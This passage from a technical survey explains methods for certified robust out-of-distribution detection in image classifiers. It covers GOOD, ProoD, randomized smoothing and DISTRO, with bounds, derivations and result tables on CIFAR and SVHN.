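GOOD's training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of dogs and trucks after the CIFAR images are removed. To guarantee low confidence around such a picture, the network must produce nearly equal logits across classes for every image in the ball around it. If the network cannot distinguish a dog in the outlier set from the dogs in CIFAR-10, it can only do this by becoming less confident about all of them. OE has the same problem in a milder form, since it penalises confidence only on the unaltered picture.

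Quantile-GOOD exempts the most difficult outliers from the guarantee. Each training batch contains 128 in-distribution images and 128 outliers. The method ranks the outliers by $L(z;\varepsilon)$ and applies that loss to the share $q$ with the lowest values. For the rest it uses $L(z;0)$, which penalizes high confidence on the image itself but not in the ball around it. GOOD80, which produced the chimpanzee's certificate, uses $q$ = 80%. GOOD0 gives no outlier a guarantee and is effectively a variant of OE.

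Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks for eight values of $q$. The results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.01 were:

| Outliers with a guarantee | Clean AUC | AAUC | GAUC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 88.5% |
| 40% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% | 89.5% |
| 60% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 90.1% |
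| 90% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 90.2% |
| 95% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 90.1% |

As $q$ increases, the guaranteed AUC (GAUC) rises and the clean AUC falls. Guaranteeing the final 5% of outliers is an especially poor trade-off, since it raises the GAUC by 3.4 points but lowers the clean AUC by 10.3. These outliers have the highest confidence bounds, and presumably many of them show CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 arguably the best compromise. It is also the strictest version in the table that beats an ordinary network's clean AUC of 84.3%, though GOOD90 would suit a user who cares more about attacks.

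Accuracy hardly changes, because a network can lower its confidence without changing which class it ranks first. But the confidence scores become less useful for detection. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 81.0% for GOOD0, 64.1% for GOOD80 and 49.6% for GOOD100. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, it rose from 18.9% for GOOD0 to 34.7% for GOOD100. Confidence varies less across images in GOOD100, the strictest network, so its scores for the two sets are closer together.

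The table also shows that training tightens IBP. The gap between the AAUC and the GAUC falls from 20.6 points with $q$ = 20% to 0.5 with $q$ = 100%. Any further improvement would therefore have to come from a different network.

This trade-off is almost absent on SVHN. Few of the training outliers look like house numbers, so a network can have flat regions around them without losing confidence on digits. With CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, GOOD100 trained on SVHN had a clean AUC of 99.7% and a GAUC of 98.1%, even with the larger radius of 0.03.

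### The price in architecture and accuracy

GOOD's network is shallow to limit the error that IBP accumulates across layers. The version for CIFAR-10 and SVHN has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with wide layers to make up for the lack of depth. The first fully connected layer joins 65,536 values to 512 units, which takes about 33.6 million weights, roughly 95% of the total. Meinke and colleagues report a network size of 135 MB, compared with 11 MB for the certified part of ProoD, which needs only one bound per image.

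A reviewer asked about deeper networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues replied that they had managed to train a 20-layer residual network, with somewhat lower GAUCs, and suspected that a better training schedule might close the gap. The meta-review asked them to state the difficulty with deeper models as a limitation.

Whether GOOD reduces accuracy depends on the comparison. GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network with this architecture and slightly below OE's 90.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues could therefore claim a guarantee with almost no loss in accuracy. But the architecture itself lowers accuracy. In tests by Meinke and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18, which GOOD could not use, reached 95.0%, making about half as many errors as GOOD80. When they retrained GOOD with OpenImages as the outliers, GOOD80 reached 87.4% and GOOD100 reached 87.0%.

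GOOD did much worse on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues used the original code with the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10, and every resulting network had an accuracy below 25%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. They left GOOD out of their CIFAR-100 comparison. The number of classes may be part of the reason for the failure. With $K$ classes there are $K^2$ logit differences to bound, which is 100 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, and the loss always penalizes the largest. GOOD might still work on CIFAR-100, since nobody tuned the settings for it, but the failure shows how delicate the training is.

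GOOD is much more accurate than networks certified on the in-distribution, which have to predict the correct class for every image in the ball around an in-distribution image. The best IBP accuracies that Bitterwolf and colleagues cite are 71.2% on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255 (about 0.008), and 85.2% on SVHN, with a radius of 0.01. GOOD80 has 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and GOOD100 has 96.3% on SVHN, both with larger radii.

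The difference probably arises because the network can ignore the image around an outlier and output equal logits, which is the easiest behavior to certify with intervals. Around a photograph of a cat, it must respond to the features that distinguish cats from dogs but not to small changes in the pixels. GOOD neither requires nor guarantees this. The researchers found useful certificates around in-distribution images only for very small radii, so an attacker may still be able to change the network's prediction from cat to dog.

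### Balls around given images

A reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues' paper objected to the phrase "worst case OOD detection" because it suggests a guarantee for arbitrary OOD inputs, when the proof covers only the balls around particular outliers. The reviewer wrote that the method might, in principle, provide no extra robustness on images from a new collection. The researchers agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and suggested "adversarially robust OOD detection" instead. They also conceded that the transfer from training outliers to other image sets is observed empirically and cannot be proved, and pointed out that certified robustness on the in-distribution has the same limitation. The reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 8 but maintained that training outliers may not represent those met in use.

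For any image, IBP produces a valid upper bound on the network's confidence throughout the surrounding ball, whether or not the network has seen anything like that image. Training cannot guarantee that this bound will be low, but it often is on the test sets, none of which the network saw in training. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because the 50 million training outliers typically appear only once each.

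Letters are the clearest exception. GOOD100, trained on MNIST digits with a radius of 0.3, separated unaltered handwritten letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for OE, but its GAUC on the same letters was 3.3%. Low confidence therefore transferred to the letters, while the guarantee hardly did. A letter can be close to a digit, and at this radius the ball around an "l" may well contain an image that looks like a 1.

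A second reviewer wanted a larger radius for photographs. An ideal detector would reject outliers even with visible noise, since a noisy chimpanzee is still not a dog, whereas attacks on classifiers usually have to be invisible. In reply, the researchers trained a GOOD80 network for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, about three times the original 0.01. At the larger radius, its GAUC against CIFAR-100 was 43.2%, compared with 36.7% for a network trained at 0.01. But the wider guarantee again weakened ordinary detection, with a clean AUC of 78.6% instead of 85.9%.

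### Certifying networks that were not trained for it

IBP gives OE, ACET and ordinary networks a GAUC of 0 at the radii in these tests. The first reviewer asked whether the networks were really weak or the bound was just loose, and suggested testing smaller radii. The researchers reduced the radius by factors of ten, starting at 0.1. The GAUC first rose above zero at $10^{-6}$ for ACET and $10^{-7}$ for OE, and was still zero at $10^{-7}$ for the ordinary network. A change of $10^{-6}$ is thousands of times smaller than one brightness level, and ACET withstands most attacks at 0.01, so for ACET at least, the zero GAUC is probably due largely to IBP's loose bound.

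Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, look for better bounds on such networks without retraining them. They put back some of the dependencies between layers that IBP discards. In the two-input example, choose any function $\lambda(h)$ of the two hidden units. Then

$$\max_x\,(h_1 - h_2) \;\leq\; \max_h\,\big[h_1 - h_2 - \lambda(h)\big] + \max_x\,\lambda\big(h(x)\big),$$

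where $x$ ranges over the ball and $h$ over the intervals from IBP. The inequality holds because the $\lambda$ terms cancel at the true worst case, and each maximum is at least as large as its value there. With $\lambda = 0$, the right-hand side is the IBP bound of 0.5. With $\lambda = (h_1 - h_2)/2$ it is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, and with $\lambda = h_1 - h_2$ it is 0.3, which is exact.

A deep network needs one such function, or multiplier, for each hidden layer. The calculation then splits into a separate maximisation per layer, and an optimiser adjusts the multipliers to minimise the total. Any multipliers give a valid bound if the final maximisations are solved exactly or bounded from above. Berrada and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the exact answer for expected outputs, but finding them is intractable in general, so they restrict the multipliers to simple families of functions.

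Because the multipliers can be arbitrary functions, the method also covers networks with random components. Berrada and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction and averages the results. Against CIFAR-100, the network's certified AUC was 0% with earlier verification methods and 29% with the new one. In another test, where the attacker could add random noise from a set of distributions, the new method raised the certified AUC from 5% to 23%.

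Meinke and colleagues note that Berrada and colleagues also obtained guarantees for ACET models, but that GOOD's guarantees are significantly better. The dropout network's 29% is also below GOOD80's 42.3%, although the two networks differ in more than their training. Better verification can recover part of what IBP misses, but training a network to be easy to verify achieved more in these results.

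## ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

In GOOD, one network must both classify photographs and keep its IBP bounds tight around outliers, which limits its depth and accuracy. ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution, and only this network needs a certificate. An ordinary classifier of any size, trained much as in OE, supplies the class probabilities.

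### One bound for all classes

Let $w(x)$ be the discriminator's probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and let $s_k(x)$ be the classifier's softmax probabilities for $K$ classes. ProoD outputs

$$p_k(x) = w(x)\,s_k(x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

ProoD uses CCU's formula with a neural network discriminator in place of the two density models. As in CCU, the blend never changes which class ranks first, so adding the discriminator to a trained classifier doesn't change its accuracy.

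As in CCU, setting the classifier's highest probability to 1 caps the confidence at $w(x) + (1-w(x))/K$. This cap increases with $w$, so over a ball $B(x)$ it is highest where $w$ is highest:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} p_k(x') \;\leq\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x' \in B(x)} w(x').$$

With ten classes and a certified maximum of 0.2 for the discriminator, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 anywhere in the ball. The bound does not depend on the classifier, which can therefore have any depth.

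GOOD has to bound the difference between every pair of logits, but the discriminator has a single output $g(x)$, with $w(x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Since $w$ rises with $g$, one upper bound on $g$ from IBP also gives an upper bound on $w$, regardless of the number of classes. Meinke and colleagues found the discriminator much more stable to train than GOOD, and it worked on CIFAR-100, where their attempts with GOOD had failed.

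The classifier can keep confidence low on unaltered out-of-distribution images, while the discriminator limits confidence when an attacker alters them. Suppose the classifier gives an unaltered chimpanzee photograph at most 15% for any class. ProoD's confidence is then at most 15% whatever the discriminator's output, because blending with a uniform guess can only lower it. If an attacker alters the photograph until the classifier gives 99% to "dog", but the discriminator's certified maximum is 0.2, the blended confidence is still at most 27.8%. If that maximum is 0.95, the certificate guarantees only that confidence stays at or below 95.5%, which does little to limit an attacker who can fool the classifier.

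### Training the discriminator on its worst case

The discriminator learns from in-distribution images $x$ and training outliers $z$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big],$$

where $\overline{g}(z)$ is the IBP upper bound on $g$ in the $l_\infty$ ball around $z$. With $g(z)$ itself in the second term, this would be ordinary logistic regression. Suppose an outlier has $g(z) = -2$, which means a 12% probability of being in-distribution, but its bound is $\overline{g}(z) = 1$. The ordinary loss would be 0.13 and the loss on the bound is 1.31, so training keeps working on an outlier that an ordinary discriminator already handles well.

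ProoD treats only outliers this way. For an in-distribution image, such as a photograph of a dog, the loss uses the unaltered image, because ProoD does not guarantee that a manipulated version will still be accepted.

The CIFAR discriminator has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its largest layer connects 16,384 values to 128 units and has about 2.1 million weights, a sixteenth as many as GOOD's largest layer. The whole discriminator takes up 11 MB, less than a third of the memory the ResNet-18 classifier needs. Making the discriminator bigger doesn't seem to help. Meinke and colleagues trained ten versions with five to eight layers and various widths, and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUC.

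As with GOOD, the radius grows slowly during training, from 0 to 0.01 over the first 300 of 1,000 epochs. The weight of the outlier term rises over the same period. The full run takes about 16 hours on one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, although the researchers report that 100 epochs would have been enough.

### A classifier trained around a frozen discriminator

The classifier then trains on the OE loss, but with the blended probabilities $p_k$ in place of its own $s_k$. The discriminator stays frozen because its certificate depends on its weights, and the OE loss has no term for the worst case in a ball. If training could change the discriminator, it could raise $w$ on photographs of dogs and cats without controlling the bounds around outliers. The two networks also need different schedules, since the classifier trains for only 100 epochs, about four hours and twenty minutes, and doesn't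 need a slowly growing radius.

Semi-joint training freezes the discriminator and trains the classifier in combination with it. A simpler alternative is to train an OE network on its own and combine it with the discriminator afterwards. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, Meinke and colleagues measured a GAUC of 51.8% against SVHN for the simpler version and 53.3% for the semi-joint one. Against CIFAR-100, they measured 44.7% and 46.1%. The bounds around the outliers are identical in both versions because they depend only on the discriminator, so the improvement must come from higher confidence on the in-distribution images. The classifier probably learns to make up for the confidence that the blend removes.

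The gain is small, so the simpler version may often be preferable. It adds a certificate to an existing OE network without retraining it.

### The bias shift

During training, the discriminator receives as many outliers as in-distribution images, and each outlier counts at its worst point. As a result, the discriminator's $w$ tends to be low even on photographs of dogs. Low values help the guarantee but can harm ordinary detection. ProoD therefore adds a constant $\Delta \geq 0$ to $g$ after training the discriminator and before training the classifier.

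The constant has an interpretation in terms of Bayes' rule. For a perfect discriminator,

$$e^{g(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{1-w(x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{in})}{p(x\mid\text{out})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{in})}{p(\text{out})}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds that $x$ is in-distribution. Adding $\Delta$ to $g$ multiplies these odds by $e^\Delta$, which is equivalent to assuming that the ratio of in-distribution images to outliers is $e^\Delta$ times what it was in training. Training used equal numbers of each, so $\Delta = 3$ corresponds to about 20 in-distribution images per outlier. The certificate remains valid because the bound on $g$ also shifts by $\Delta$.

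It does become weaker. A certified maximum of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 0.83, and the bound on the confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85. Whether 0.85 is still useful depends on how confident ProoD is about in-distribution images, since their confidence rises too. Take a photograph of a dog to which the classifier gives 95% for "dog" and the discriminator originally gives $w = 0.5$:

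| Shift | Confidence on the dog | Bound for the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta = 0$ | 52.5% | 28.0% |
| $\Delta = 3$ | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| $\Delta = 6$ | 94.8% | 99.1% |

The pair counts towards the GAUC for the first two shifts but not for the last. A large shift pushes $w$ towards 1 for every image, so the 5% shortfall in the classifier's confidence about the dog outweighs the small difference between the two values of $w$.

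The true frequency of outliers, where known, could determine $\Delta$. Meinke and colleagues had no such figure, so they trained classifiers with shifts from 0 to 6 and measured the clean AUC and the GAUC on images from OpenImages, the source of the training outliers. Among the shifts with a higher clean AUC than OE, they chose the one with the highest GAUC. If no shift beat OE, they chose the one with the highest clean AUC. This gave $\Delta = 3$ for CIFAR-10 and $\Delta = 5$ for CIFAR-100, the latter corresponding to about 148 in-distribution images per outlier. This rule gives ordinary detection priority over the guarantee. Someone more worried about attacks could choose a smaller shift without retraining the discriminator.

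Training $\Delta$ by gradient descent would make the guarantee useless. The loss on in-distribution images falls as $w$ approaches 1, so training would keep raising $\Delta$. The outlier term would do little to prevent this, because the classifier can learn to predict uniformly on unaltered outliers by itself. In the end $w$ would be close to 1 everywhere, and ProoD would be an ordinary OE network with a bound near 100%.

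### The discriminator alone and the full model

Meinke and colleagues also tested the discriminator by itself, with $w(x)$ as the score. The radius is 0.01 throughout.

| Trained on | Tested against | Discriminator, AUC | Discriminator, GAUC | ProoD, AUC | ProoD, GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 72.6% | 65.6% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
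| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 61.0% | 58.2% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 52.1% | 76.6% | 17.3% |

The discriminator is poor at detecting unaltered outliers. On smooth noise, the one trained with CIFAR-100 had an AUC of only 29.6%, so it usually ranked the noise above the photographs. The CIFAR-10 discriminator reached just 64.8% on unseen images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, while the full model reached 99.8%. New kinds of outliers therefore cannot explain all of the weakness. Keeping $g$ low throughout the ball around every outlier probably prevents the discriminator from using many of the fine details that an ordinary network relies on. In return, altering an image barely changes the discriminator's score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its worst-case AUC is at most 7.0 points below its clean AUC.

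Adding the classifier raises the clean AUC on that pair by 25.7 points and lowers the GAUC by 12.3. The classifier cannot raise the GAUC. ProoD's confidence on an in-distribution image $x$ is at most $1/K + (K-1)\,w(x)/K$, so it can exceed an outlier's bound only if $w(x)$ exceeds the discriminator's certified maximum for that outlier. In that case, the discriminator alone already guarantees that the image ranks above the outlier. The classifier can therefore only remove guaranteed correct rankings, which it does when it is unsure about an in-distribution image.

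This helps explain why the GAUC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN falls from 58.2% to 19.7%. A classifier with a hundred classes is unsure about many of its own test images, and the shift of 5 leaves little difference between the discriminator's values. A better classifier could recover some of the loss, but raising the GAUC above 58.2% would require a better discriminator.

The discriminator alone also gives a limit on FPR95 under attack. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it provably accepts at most 84.9% of the altered house numbers, while the full model's certified bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Proof that the discriminator catches at least 15% of attacked images is of little practical use, though, especially as it misses 76.9% of the unaltered ones.

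The design also works at higher resolution. With a ResNet-50 classifying nine kinds of animals from ImageNet, ProoD had GAUCs of 57.5% against flowers, 65.7% against cars and 67.4% against aircraft. Meinke and colleagues believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for OOD detection on high-resolution images. Flowers are the hardest of the three, possibly because some of the animal photographs show insects on flowers.

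### How tight the bound is

ProoD's AAUC was at most 1.4 points above its GAUC on every test set in the main comparison. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AAUC was 54.1% and the GAUC was 53.3%. On this pair, a stronger attack could therefore lower the AAUC by at most 0.8 points, and a more precise verification method could raise the GAUC by at most the same amount. GOOD80 trained on the same outliers had a much wider gap, with an AAUC of 76.8% and a GAUC of 43.4%.

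ProoD's bound could be loose because IBP may overestimate the discriminator's maximum and because the derivation replaces the classifier's highest probability with 1. The small gap shows that neither loosens the bound much on these sets. It also shows that the attacks drove the classifier's confidence close to 100% around most outliers, so nearly all the remaining protection under attack came from the discriminator.

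Uniform noise, which Meinke and colleagues report separately, is an exception. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, ProoD's GAUC on noise was 35.0% and its AAUC 94.7%. Both were 46.7% for the discriminator alone, so IBP is not the cause of the gap. The attacks failed to make the classifier confident about noise, but the bound is calculated as if they could. The classifier may be robust on noise, or a stronger attack might succeed. Meinke and colleagues lean towards the latter.

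### Low confidence far from the data

Like CCU, ProoD avoids the overconfidence that ReLU networks show far from their training data. The discriminator is also a ReLU network, so its output could otherwise grow without limit along a ray and push $w$ to 1. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by writing each output-layer weight as $-e^{h}$ and training $h$, which keeps every weight negative.

The last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, so its outputs are never negative. The output layer's weights are negative, so each active hidden unit lowers $g$, and $g$ never exceeds the output layer's constant. The hidden units act as evidence against an image being in-distribution. At the start of training, they would otherwise make $g$ negative for every image, so the researchers set the initial constant to 3.

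Theorem 1 in the ProoD paper describes what happens along a ray $\beta x$ as $\beta$ grows. As in the overconfidence theorem, the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the last hidden layer is an affine function, $\beta Ux + d$. Its components are never negative, so no component of $Ux$ can be negative. If $Ux$ is not zero, at least one component is positive, and that unit's output grows without limit. Its negative weight then drives $g$ to minus infinity, so $w$ goes to 0 and every class probability tends to $1/K$. The printed proof has a sign error in one formula for $w$, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

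A discriminator with one input shows why the theorem needs the condition $Ux \neq 0$. Let

$$g(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

At $x = 0$ both units are off and $w$ is 95.3%. At $x = 4$ it is 50%, and at $x = 14$ it is 0.005%, which caps ten-class confidence at 10.004%. $w$ falls in the same way to the left of zero. If the second unit is missing, every hidden unit is off for all negative $x$, so $Ux$ is zero there and $w$ stays at 95.3%. The confidence still cannot approach 100%, because $g$ cannot exceed its constant, but it need not fall to $1/K$.

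Meinke and colleagues looked for such directions in their CIFAR-10 discriminator. They used gradient ascent to maximise $g$, taking 20,000 steps on a sphere of radius 100 and another 20,000 on one of radius 1,000. In all 100 directions that the search produced, $w$ eventually fell to 0. When they moved away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions, the confidence of ordinary, OE and ACET networks rose to its maximum. GOOD's confidence stayed low because its last hidden units were all off in the regions they examined, but this isn't guaranteed in other directions.

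The theorem is weaker than CCU's in one respect, because it gives a limit along each ray but not the distance at which confidence becomes low. The researchers noticed no harm to accuracy, clean detection or the GAUC from the restriction that the theorem requires.

### Larger radii and robust classifiers

Meinke and colleagues also evaluated the same discriminators, without retraining them, at a radius of 8/255, which is standard in much of the research on adversarial examples.

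| Trained on | Tested against | GAUC at 0.01 | GAUC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 13.7% |

Tripling the radius lowers the scores by three to seven points. The bounds are somewhat looser at the larger radius. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AAUC is 50.8%, which is 3.9 points above the GAUC.

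A user who also wants protection against attacks on in-distribution images can replace ProoD's classifier with one trained to resist them. Meinke and colleagues did so with a published CIFAR-10 network that classifies 87.4% of unaltered test images correctly and 58.5% under attack at 8/255. Adding the discriminator changes neither accuracy, because the combined model ranks the classes in the same order. Against SVHN, the discriminator raised the clean AUC from 90.0% to 90.4%, the AAUC from 84.0% to 84.5% and the GAUC from 0 to 17.9%.

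That GAUC is far below the standard ProoD model's 53.3%, even though both models use the same discriminator and shift and so have identical bounds around the house numbers. The difference comes entirely from the robust classifier's lower confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Its AAUC of 84.5% suggests that it withstands attacks well, but this doesn't improve the bound, which is computed as if an attacker could always push the classifier's confidence to 100%. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) keeps the certified discriminator and puts a denoiser in front of the classifier.

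## Guarantees from random noise

Interval bounds give useful certificates only for networks trained to keep those bounds tight, such as GOOD and ProoD's discriminator. Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, including an existing OE network, because it uses only the network's outputs. It averages these outputs over many copies of an image, each with different random noise. The averaged confidence changes slowly between neighbouring images, even if the network's individual outputs change sharply.

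### Why the average changes slowly

Let $F_k(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to class $k$. The smoothed model outputs

$$G_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F_k(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

so each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud around it. Those of a second image $x'$ form an identical cloud, shifted by the Euclidean distance $r$ between the images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap almost completely and the two averages cover nearly the same pictures.

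A first bound comes from the slope of $G_k$. In a direction $v$ of length 1, the slope is $\mathbb{E}[\langle v,\delta\rangle F_k(x+\delta)]/\sigma^2$. Since $F_k$ lies between 0 and 1, this is at most $\mathbb{E}|\langle v,\delta\rangle|/\sigma^2$, which equals $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ for Gaussian noise. If the averaged confidence at $x$ is $p$, then

$$\max_k G_k(x') \;\leq\; p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

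Franco and colleagues use this linear bound, although it is twice as steep as necessary. The noise averages to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from $F_k$ leaves the slope unchanged, and $F_k - 1/2$ is at most 1/2 in absolute value.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight Euclidean guarantee for the predicted class in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and the same kind of argument gives a tight bound on confidence. Among all networks whose average confidence over noisy copies of $x$ is $p$, the worst case is the one with the highest average at $x'$. Moving the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x'$ makes images farther in that direction more common, so this network gives the class 100% confidence beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move and 0% before it.

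Only the noise along the move determines which side a copy falls on, and that noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below $t$. An average of $p$ at $x$ puts $x$ at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations past the boundary, which is a negative number if $p$ is below 1/2. The move adds $r/\sigma$, so

$$\max_k G_k(x') \;\leq\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

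For an image with an averaged confidence of 20%, the bounds are:

| $r/\sigma$ | Linear bound | Linear bound, half the slope | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39.9% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 179.6% | 99.8% | 87.7% |

The last column gives the best possible bound when only the network's average at $x$ is known. But the network that reaches this bound is unusual, because it gives the class 100% on a fifth of the noisy copies and 0% on the rest. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar et al., 2020) tightens the bound by also using the distribution of the scores under noise. Suppose the network gives no class more than 20% on any of 10,000 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, it exceeds 20% on fewer than 0.07% of all possible copies. Moving $x$ by half a standard deviation of the noise can raise that share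 to at most 0.35%, so the averaged confidence stays below 20.3%, compared with 36.6% when only the average is used.

### What a noise certificate covers

The bound applies to the averaged model, not the original network. A network could assign 99% confidence to one manipulated picture and 10% to nearly all its noisy copies. The averaged confidence would be about 10%, but a detector using the original network would accept the picture. The certificate covers a detector only if it averages the network's confidence over noisy copies of every image it receives.

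Nobody can compute the exact average for a large network, so the detector estimates it from a sample. This makes the guarantee probabilistic, as Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) note in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*. Suppose the sample average is 20% and the certificate may fail with a probability of 0.001. A standard inequality then shows that the true average is below 38.6% for 100 noisy copies and below 21.9% for 10,000. At $r/\sigma = 0.5$, the tight bound is 58% for 100 copies and 39% for 10,000. The larger sample takes 10,000 forward passes (runs of the network) for a single image, whereas IBP needs little more computation than one forward pass.

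The certificate also differs from those in GOOD and ProoD because it covers an $l_2$ ball rather than an $l_\infty$ ball. With $\sigma = 0.12$, the corners of an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.01 are 4.6 standard deviations from its centre, which is enough to raise the bound from 20% to 99.99%. Increasing $\sigma$ to 1.1 would reduce the distance to half a standard deviation, but that much noise would obscure the image, since pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

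At $\sigma = 0.12$, half a standard deviation is a distance of 0.06. Within that distance, an attacker could change one pixel value by 15 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about a quarter of a level each, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The certificate is therefore useful against changes to a few pixels but of little use against the faint, image-wide changes in the chimpanzee example.

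Smoothing also requires a network that works well on noisy images. Given such a network, the method scales to large models. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with a Euclidean norm below 0.5, when no other certified defence had yet worked on that dataset.

### Certifying the wrong decision

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) applies smoothing to Dirichlet-based models. These networks output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set, and describe it with a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of these numbers over all classes, and the sum acts like a count of relevant training examples. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50% for each class, but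 (1, 1) reflects almost no evidence and suggests an unfamiliar image, while (100, 100) suggests a familiar but ambiguous one.

The detector's score is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. When Kopetzki and colleagues attacked this score by altering SVHN images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve for a CIFAR-10 model called PostNet fell from 81.8% to 23.3%.

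To obtain a certificate, they set a threshold on the entropy, turning the score into an in-or-out decision, and let the noisy copies vote. If a share $p$ above one half votes for the same answer, the majority cannot change within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. They chose each model's threshold to maximise its accuracy on validation data. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the models had these certified shares:

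| Model | CIFAR-10, certified as in-distribution | CIFAR-10, certified as OOD | SVHN, certified as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| PostNet | 23.6% | 74.9% | 99.3% |
| DDNet | 63.7% | 35.1% | 27.9% |
| EvNet | 53.2% | 43.0% | 54.9% |

Nearly every CIFAR-10 image receives a certificate, but the certified decision is often wrong. PostNet rejects almost all the house numbers, but also three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, which it should accept. PriorNet accepts too many images, including house numbers it should reject. Noise probably shifts the entropy of both kinds of image in the same direction, past a threshold that worked for unaltered images. Kopetzki and colleagues consider a certified wrong decision worse than an adversarial example, because no small change to the image will correct it.

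Training on noisy images helped three of the four models. DDNet's certified share rose to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and 86.3% on SVHN. PriorNet went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything, and certified only 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. A certificate of stability is therefore evidence of good detection only if the errors on both image sets are also reported.

### DISTRO: a denoiser before the classifier

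Most classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, so DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, removes the noise before classification. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, applies a diffusion model once, and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. DISTRO uses only one step because that is enough to clean up the image, and repeated steps would replace its details with invented ones. ProoD's discriminator receives the original image, and DISTRO blends the two outputs as ProoD does.

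The denoiser makes the classifier much more resistant to attacks on in-distribution images. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. Both classified 95.5% of unaltered images correctly. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so some of this improvement may reflect a weak attack.

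The OOD detection results were averaged over several image sets, including CIFAR-100, SVHN and two kinds of noise. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the $l_\infty$ radius was 0.01.

| | OE | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AUC | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| AAUC, $l_\infty$ | 37.9% | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| GAUC, $l_\infty$ | 0.0% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| "GAUC", Euclidean | 46.9% | 52.4% | 89.0% |
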